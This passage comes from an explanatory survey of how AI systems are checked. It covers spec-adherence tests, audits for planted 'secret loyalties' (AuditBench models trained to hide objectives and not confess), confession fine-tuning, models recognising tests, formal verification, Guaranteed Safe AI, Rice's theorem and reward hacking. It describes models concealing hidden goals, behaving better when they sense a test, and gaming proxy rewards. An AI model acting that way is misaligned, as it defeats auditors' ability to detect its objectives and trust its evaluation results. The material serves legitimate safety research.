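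These rates are not comparable with SpecEval's, because the prompts, the judges and the versions of the documents all differ, so they don't show that violations have fallen from 18 per cent to 2. Developers' own figures have the same limitation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow its spec. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the card's safety scores directly with scores published elsewhere, since its policies, graders and test questions change over time. OpenAI also ran those tests without the safeguards that surround the model in use, so the scores describe the trained model and not the whole deployed system.

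### What the spec leaves out

Chan's survey of the evidence on adherence finds further gaps. Some behaviour in a spec has no obvious test. OpenAI's spec says that an agent should act within an agreed scope and pause to ask for approval where appropriate. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, discusses destructive actions but does not clearly include a test of whether the model pauses to ask. Tests may also measure the wrong thing. For example, a test made of short exchanges can miss violations that appear only after many hours of conversation. When a violation becomes public, outsiders often can't tell whether it was a single accident or part of a pattern.

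The overall rate is also hard to interpret. Chan doubts that the difference between 95 and 98 per cent adherence is necessarily meaningful, and the right target depends on the rule. A rate of 95 per cent may be good for expressing uncertainty appropriately, but it is terrible for refusing to produce sexual content about children. Chan also worries that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to make their specs vaguer, or to leave out behaviour they expect to have trouble achieving.

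Chan proposes that developers report a result for every behaviour in the spec or explain why they have none. They would also publish adherence rates from actual use and a list of serious violations. This would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing rule, but outsiders would still have difficulty checking the reports' accuracy.

Readers would also learn little about secret loyalties from the reports. As Chan points out, a published spec is unlikely to disclose one, so a model can follow its spec and still have a secret loyalty. Suppose someone trained a chatbot to favour a particular supplier whenever a business asks which accounting software to buy. The spec probably requires the chatbot to be honest and even-handed, so this behaviour would violate it. But testers who write 20 prompts about even-handedness will probably ask about politics and religion, and the chatbot will pass. To detect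 the loyalty, they would have to think of asking about accounting software, and ask often enough to notice that the chatbot recommended one supplier unusually often.

### Searching for an objective that nobody declared

An alignment audit is a broader search, in which investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour without a list of rules to work from. Researchers test whether audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The planted objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways the developer does not want, and further training had taught the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective.

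FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that auditors succeeded only when they had access to the model's weights (its parameters) and its training data. The team that could only query the model failed, and FAI notes that most outside auditors have no more access than that. The result is suggestive, but it comes from four teams and one model. A different team might have succeeded with queries alone, and because the successful auditors had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which mattered more.

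AuditBench allows many more trials, because an AI agent takes the place of the human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treated everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

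The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool. The table gives some of the success rates.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
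| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| A way to push the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Answers whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Messages that the target wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| The target's continuations of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The most successful tools got the target to write text in a role other than the assistant's, where its training not to confess had less effect. For example, the investigator rarely caught the model that favoured Anthropic's staff by chatting with it. When the researchers made this model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had been full of them. The investigator then claimed to work at various AI companies and noticed the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs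 on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Tools that examined the model's internal activity performed worse than the best of these. They raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Pushing a model towards honesty often led it to admit to faults it did not have, which the investigator then wasted time pursuing.

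Two differences may explain the apparent conflict with FAI's account of the earlier experiment, in which query access was not enough. Sheshadri and colleagues count as querying some things that ordinary users often can't do, such as writing the opening words of a model's answer or making it continue plain text, because many providers don't allow them. The AuditBench investigator also never saw the training data, which may have been the more useful half of what the successful human teams received.

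Training data can contain direct evidence of a planted loyalty. If someone added thousands of conversations that praise one company, an auditor might find them by searching the data for company names, without having to guess which question would trigger the behaviour. This works only if the developer hands over the real data, and a dishonest developer could remove those conversations first. Publishing fingerprints of the data before training and then re-running some segments of the training would make that much harder. Verifying the training can therefore improve an audit, but the audit is still necessary.

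An auditor who has the weights can also run as many tests as the budget allows, fine-tune a copy, or compare the model with an earlier version. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than investigators who only asked the model questions.

The hardest AuditBench targets had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real audits may be harder, because the investigator in AuditBench knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses. A real auditor has to decide whether a model has a hidden objective, and these success rates don't measure how often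 an auditor would wrongly conclude that it does. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that behaviour planted by a short burst of fine-tuning is easier to detect than behaviour that develops gradually. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more, though.

A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that planted loyalties have escaped query-only audits. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors.

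Auditors are often short of time, too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Training models to confess

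Auditors could also ask a model what it is trying to do, if they could trust the answer. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make models more honest about this. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which a user asks a factual question, then asks whether the model's answer was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives.

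The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective. In one, they told it to arrange flights for conference visitors, book only with American Airlines, which cost far more, and keep this confidential. When they questioned it afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective every time. The fine-tuned version nearly always admitted it, and when it had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed at most 1 per cent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, against 0 for the original. With further questions, the researchers obtained between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

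Fine-tuning made the model more honest under questioning, but it still pursued its hidden objectives as often as before. It also disclosed its instructions even when it had failed to carry them out.

All these objectives were in the system prompt, where the model could read them. The method might therefore work well against an operator who secretly adds an instruction, provided that auditors could replace the usual model with the fine-tuned one and leave the prompt unchanged. A loyalty that comes from training may be harder to detect, because the model may be unable to describe it. The AuditBench models offer some hope, since they often confessed to behaviour they had acquired in training until the researchers trained them not to. However, anyone who deliberately plants a loyalty can also train the model not to confess to it.

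### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves during a test roughly as it does in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in openly available and commercial models. It also mentions an outside evaluator who no longer considered a leading model's test results reliable, and declined to assess its alignment, because the model so often said it might be in a test.

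An invented example shows how much this can distort an adherence rate. A chatbot breaks a certain rule in 10 per cent of the real conversations where the rule applies. It recognises 80 per cent of test conversations as tests, and in those it always follows the rule. The testers will see violations in 10 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent, which is 2 per cent of all their tests. If an earlier version broke the rule just as often in real conversations but never recognised a test, the testers would report that violations had fallen from 10 per cent to 2, although the rate in real conversations had not changed. Jakkli and colleagues could not rule out that a similar effect partly explains the falling violation rates they found.

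Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to acknowledge that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The company told readers to consider its results together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

Access to the weights can also help here. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers made a model behave more as it would in ordinary use by altering its internal activity as it ran. Auditors would still need a way to tell whether they had removed the model's awareness of being evaluated or only some signs of it.

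Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. But he also said it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. His first claim is about motives that models develop by themselves, and it does not apply to a loyalty that somebody planted.

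Chan suggests that monitoring after release could make up for some of this, because a real conversation doesn't look like a test. A developer could have a judge model grade a sample of conversations against the spec, with safeguards for users' privacy, and publish the results. This should reveal frequent faults, but a sample can easily miss a loyalty that affects only a few people, and the judge may not recognise it as a violation. Users may not complain about it either, since someone whom a chatbot has steered towards one brand of accounting software may be satisfied with it.

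## Proving that a system meets a written specification

A *formal proof*, like the theorem about two cars that never collide, shows that a system meets its specification in every case that the assumptions allow. An auditor who tests a chatbot in 300 conversations, by contrast, has to guess how it behaves in others. The cryptographic proofs of training are also narrower than a formal proof, because each concerns a single computation that has already happened. For a formal proof, the specification must be in a language precise enough for a computer to process without interpreting it. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. Programmers have used formal proofs to verify an operating-system kernel and a compiler, among other things.

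### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of numbers and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". In formal terms, if the output is b₁, b₂, …, bₘ, then

bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1.

A correct sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Suppose the specification only forbids placing a larger number directly before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list then satisfies the specification for every possible input, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers. The proof takes one line, and a proof checker will accept it.

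The programmer can repair the specification by adding "the output contains exactly the input's items". The formal version must require every number to occur as often in the output as in the input. If it only required the same numbers to appear in both lists, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would pass. Each input then has only one correct output, because there is only one way to put a given collection of numbers in ascending order.

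A proof checker could not have reported the omission, because it only checks whether the proof shows that the program meets the specification. The programmer's wish to keep the numbers is not in the program, the specification or the proof. A human reader would notice the problem quickly, because everyone knows what sorting is for. Omissions are much harder to notice in a long specification for something that nobody has built before.

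### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that came with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers, usually so that a service can keep running when one of them fails.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
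|---|---|---|
| Protocols that coordinate the computers | 0 | None |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in IronFleet's tools could make them accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |

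Fonseca and colleagues searched verified distributed systems for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs. That is impressive, because they found that even mature distributed systems without proofs have many such bugs. Most of the bugs they did find in the verified systems came from false assumptions. For example, the proof of Chapar's algorithm was valid but assumed a reliable network, and the code around the algorithm sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them.

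The IronFleet bug was more like the sorting example. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so a server has to recognise copies. If the request is to pay someone £100, a server that carries out both copies will pay £200. IronFleet had working code to prevent this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew their specification did not cover duplicates, and that they did not consider handling them part of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make that clear. Whether the omission was a bug therefore depends on what users expected, not on the proof.

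The other specification bug was a single wrong word. A test for Chapar was supposed to check that whenever a user could see a post announcing a photo, the photo was there too. The test checked for the post instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

The seven-line change also suggests a way to find some omissions. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately breaks parts of a program and checks whether the result still passes verification. If someone deleted the part of a sorting program that copies the numbers into the output, and the program still passed, the programmer would have good reason to reread the specification. A person would still have to decide whether the broken part mattered. The method also needs a program that does more than its specification requires, so it would not have helped a programmer who had written the empty-list program from the start.

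Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes and advise caution about generalising from 16 bugs. Still, their results suggest that the proofs worked very well on the parts they covered, and that the remaining risk lay in the assumptions, the tools and the specification.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

AI systems can now write formal proofs, sometimes for problems that no person has solved. In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a statement of problem 124 in an online catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, writing the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. When Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

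Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question. But Erdős had also asked a harder version, which came from the original 1996 paper, and Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on it. The mathematician Terence Tao explained, in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of the easier version, and that without it the problem followed from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the solution within hours.

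It is unclear who made the mistake, or whether there was one. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the problem in the catalogue. Bloom agreed that it matched a question Erdős had published in 1997, but speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and written it down wrongly. If so, the error was in Erdős's own text, and everyone after him copied it accurately.

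Problem 480 is a simpler case. According to the mathematician John Carlos Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the problem's formal version.

Mathematicians can at least prevent an AI system from swapping in an easier theorem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI systems on 68 open problems using a checker called Comparator. It accepts a proof only if the proved statement and every definition it depends on are identical to a trusted copy, and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. But someone has to write the trusted copy. For 17 of the problems, software translated the question into Lean, and Bloom read each translation to check that it represented the original.

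The answer to one part of Problem 741 depends on how "density" is defined. The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of the numbers from 1 to *n* that belong to the set when *n* is very large. For some sets, this share never approaches a fixed value as *n* grows. A mathematician can require that it does (exact density), or can use the highest level to which it keeps returning (upper density) or the lowest (lower density). Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved this part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. It remains open for lower density.

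### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof about sorting doesn't need to describe the outside world, but a proof that an AI system will not hurt anyone does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods for producing such proofs, or at least numerical limits on the probability of harm. Each has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
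- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory machine may produce. The specification requires the agent to reject sequences that somebody could use to make a pathogen or poison, and to accept those that are useful for health. The world model has to describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The verifier would then show that the risk from each approved sequence is below a set limit. Without a world model, one could prove only that the machine never makes anything on a fixed list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues think this weaker guarantee is achievable fairly soon, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

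The AI system itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of chess, which are much simpler than a strategy for playing chess well. People may therefore be able to understand and check a world model even when they cannot understand the AI system.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. A document in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets, such as a constitution applied by a judge model, is at level 2. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with standardised tests at level 2, and they say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above.

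### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic for an accurate model. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, and that the guarantee should weaken accordingly. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that a system is safe for *n* steps under the model. Then

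probability that the real system is safe for *n* steps ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. This is an honest way to express doubt if someone can justify the value of ε. Because the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, it is difficult to give one for a system that runs indefinitely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state.

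Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models could exist, but a model hidden inside a dangerous AI system is of little use to an auditor. They want models that people can inspect, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable.

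Their solution is to specify a set of things people might do and prove that the system is safe for all of them. For a self-driving car, the set might include every movement a pedestrian could make at up to running speed. The proof would then not depend on predicting which of these movements a pedestrian will make. But a larger set forces the car to be more cautious. If the set includes pedestrians jumping in front of the car at any moment, perhaps only a car that stays parked can be proved safe.

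Better physics would not remove these difficulties. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Some Guaranteed Safe AI researchers therefore want to extend proofs down to the chips and sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is wrong and keeping a backup ready, since simply switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous.

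Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a test whose designers never wrote down their assumptions. However, it does not show that the assumptions are more likely to be true, and readers who see the word "guaranteed" may forget to ask whether they are.

### Who writes the specification?

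By definition, a Guaranteed Safe AI system has a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, and people "should ideally" determine those criteria by collective deliberation. The word "ideally" allows a developer to write the specification alone. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a formal specification still makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can examine it and challenge its assumptions, as they already do in other safety-critical industries.

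Most of the public can't read probabilistic logic, though. They would have to rely on experts to translate it, and as problem 741 shows, a translation can involve choices that change the answer. Formal language makes a specification precise, but it may mean that fewer people can notice when the specification is wrong.

Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. To predict whether advice will do harm, the world model would need many facts about the people who might follow it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. Either way, people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

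Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They also require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once a system has met a fixed limit, it gains nothing by pushing further, as it would if it were maximizing a score with no upper limit. This should reduce the damage from a slightly wrong specification, though a limit in the wrong place can still permit something terrible.

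They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. This could be very useful. To settle which of the two readings of "exactly the input's items" is intended, such a tool could show the programmer the list 3, 1, 3 and ask whether 1, 3 is an acceptable answer, which the programmer would know immediately. If the question were whether a piece of medical advice counts as harmful, the tool might only reveal that the people in charge disagree.

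In 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI was a research agenda, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged serious unsolved problems with all three of its components. Part of their plan was for AI to take over the skilled work of writing proofs, and AI systems have since become better at it. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an agent that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. On a harder set of problems that they selected themselves, with a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and four other systems scored zero. But this progress is in pure mathematics, which doesn't require modelling things like pedestrians or diseases. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that even if their most ambitious proposals fail, there will be partial successes in narrower applications, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

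### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that AI safety faces a more basic obstacle, a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, which depend only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. Such a property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*.

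The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that somebody had a perfect safety checker, which could determine whether any program would ever print a certain forbidden word. That person could then do what Turing proved impossible:

1. Take any program *M* and any input *w*.
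2. Write a new program that silently runs *M* on *w* and prints the forbidden word if *M* stops.
3. Give the new program to the safety checker.

The new program prints the word if *M* stops and never prints it if *M* runs for ever. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether *M* stops, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem concerns a single procedure that works for all programs, so it is still possible to prove something about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print the forbidden word. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar also have proofs, though much longer ones. A developer can also use a checker that sometimes gives no result, and release only the systems that pass. This would mean rejecting some safe systems, which may be acceptable.

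In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that someone has already supplied a judge function, which returns "true" if an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model will always satisfy the judge function. They therefore recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards.

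They describe two ways to get a guarantee. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and someone could in principle check them all, but this is hopeless in practice. A 100-character message at 8 bits per character has 2⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, which is more than 10²⁴⁰.

The other way is to run the judge on every output and replace anything it rejects with a fixed answer that it accepts. The system then satisfies the judge by construction, as long as the model and the judge always finish. An AI agent that runs in a loop might not finish, so it would need a limit on its number of steps. This guarantee is easy to obtain, but a system that always gives the fixed answer would also satisfy the judge, much as the empty-list program satisfied its specification. Melo and colleagues accept that the replacements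 may make the system less accurate, and they say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

A journal published the paper in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a title that overstates the result. In the 2024 version, Melo and colleagues concede that a machine guaranteed to stop is not necessarily aligned, and that a question can be decidable in principle but take far too long to answer. They also suggest that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable, but this is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, a program could accept any whole number *n*, run *M* for *n* steps, and print the forbidden word if *M* has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but finding out whether any *n* makes it print the word would again require determining whether *M* ever stops.

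In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that exhaustive search could in principle verify one fixed, finite system. But he objects that Melo and colleagues' approach gives no guarantee across all possible finite hardware configurations, because that more general question is undecidable. The objection is correct, but a developer who wants to release one system on known hardware doesn't need that guarantee.

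Gumbau Mezquita is more concerned with AI systems that rewrite themselves. The preprint applies Rice's theorem to the property "this system's safety status will survive its next modification" and shows that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide this for every system. It concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This does not follow, because some systems are provably safe even though their behaviour keeps changing. For example, if a program's first version prints 1, its second prints 2, and so on for ever, it is easy to prove that no version will print a forbidden word. This program is far simpler than a general intelligence, but it shows that a proof can exist for a particular self-modifying system even when no procedure works for all of them.

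The preprint also describes a practical alternative, in which an AI system must attach a proof of safety to each action before taking it. The system could not take some safe actions because their proofs would be too long. A system that rewrites itself would have to stop after each change until the new version had passed verification. These restrictions would be a serious burden for a developer in a hurry, but they do not make the approach impossible. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

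*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), combines Turing's result with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI system will have some behaviour that nobody can predict. But a developer may need to predict only the behaviour that matters for safety, in a system designed to make that behaviour predictable.

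Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, and Gumbau Mezquita assumes a safety property. Both ask whether anyone can determine that an AI system meets the assumed criterion, not whether that criterion is the right one. Even if Rice's theorem were false and a perfect checker existed, it would still approve a program that always returns an empty list if the programmer had asked only for ascending order.

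## Why a faithfully followed objective can still be wrong

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a request that asks only for output in ascending order. A programmer would be unlucky to receive such a program, but a developer who trains a model is more likely to run into this kind of problem. Training tries a huge range of behaviour and reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of a gap in the objective.

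Economists had noticed a similar problem by the 1970s. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. For example, a quantity that has tracked inflation for years may stop tracking it when a central bank starts using it to set policy. Strathern later extended the idea to all measures, arguing that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. This idea, known as *Goodhart's law*, describes a tendency, so developers can't use it to determine whether a particular proxy is safe to optimise.

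### When a proxy and the true goal disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) tried to find out when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They use *reward hacking* to mean optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. In one case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of racing.

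Their definition compares *policies*, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never makes the real result worse.

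Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided that the robot doesn't choose at random which rooms to clean. The kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room, so leaving it out never makes the proxy rank a less valuable result higher.

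But the second proxy becomes hackable too if the robot may act at random:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Roll a die, clean everything on a six, otherwise clean nothing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean everything | 3 | 2 |

The owner would rather have a clean kitchen than a one-in-six chance of a clean house, while the proxy favours the die.

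Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can nearly always be hacked. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them values every policy equally or both rank all policies in the same order. (Their abstract mentions only the first exception, a constant reward.) Neither exception helps a developer much, because a constant reward gives training nothing to improve, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to write as the true reward.

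The die shows why the theorem holds. Cleaning everything is the best policy under both rewards, and cleaning nothing is the worst. Cleaning only the kitchen lies a third of the way from worst to best on the true reward, but at the very bottom on the proxy. A gamble that gives the best policy some chance below one third, and otherwise follows the worst, is therefore worse than cleaning only the kitchen on the true reward but better on the proxy. A gamble like this exists unless both rewards put every policy at the same position between worst and best, in which case their rankings are identical. The argument assumes that the robot can roll once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for policies under which the robot chooses afresh in each situation, but they reach the same conclusion.

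Restricting attention to policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, and neither does requiring policies to be nearly free of randomness. Restricting attention to a finite list of policies does help, because for any true reward there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The exception is a degenerate case that Skalse and colleagues missed, an omission that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. However, the developer still has to find that proxy. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. This proxy is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy prefers a clean attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) to a clean kitchen. The developer would therefore have to know whether the kitchen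 is worth more than 2.5 points, and a developer who knew the true values that precisely would have less need of a proxy.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny and training would never find either. The definition also covers excellent behaviour that the proxy undervalues, and they give the unrealistic example of a robot that could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Calling a proxy "hackable" therefore means that reward hacking is possible, however unlikely. In an earlier experiment that they cite, researchers built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

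Other researchers compare fewer policies. One result in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) concerns only two, a reference policy and the policy that does best on a corrected proxy. This kind of guarantee is much easier to obtain and closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether the newly trained model is worse than the one it would replace.

Even with a correct reward, a system can choose the wrong policy if it plans with an inaccurate model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable when it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Under a looser definition that ignores small errors, it finds a limited planning horizon within which a system can avoid exploitability. These results matter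 for Guaranteed Safe AI, whose proofs depend on a world model as well as a specification.

### Leaving out something people value

Skalse and colleagues show that optimising almost any proxy could make things worse, but not by how much. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a case in which the loss has no limit. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited. The developer can include only some of these attributes in the proxy, which the system then raises as far as it can.

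One example is a recommendation system with four valuable attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers have the system optimize only revenue and engagement quality. The total value of all four attributes rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes they choose.

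A simplified version with two attributes shows how. Let *a* be advertising revenue and *w* well-being, and suppose that the best the system can do is

*w* = 100 − *a*²/10,

so each additional unit of revenue costs more well-being than the one before. People value the total *a* + *w*, but the proxy counts only *a*.

| Revenue *a* (the proxy) | Well-being *w* | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
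| 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 50 | −150 | −100 |
| 100 | −900 | −800 |

Optimising the proxy raises the total up to *a* = 5. By *a* = 10 that gain is gone, and the total keeps falling indefinitely while the proxy continues to improve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under three conditions:

- The proxy stays fixed and omits at least one valued attribute, and the system keeps pushing it towards its highest possible value.
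- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse. (Formally, for every level *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set.) This usually holds when each extra unit of something is worth less to people or costs more to produce, as revenue does in the table.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If the first two conditions hold, then for any level of total value, however terrible, an omitted attribute could fall far enough to bring the total below it. This is true whichever algorithm does the optimising.

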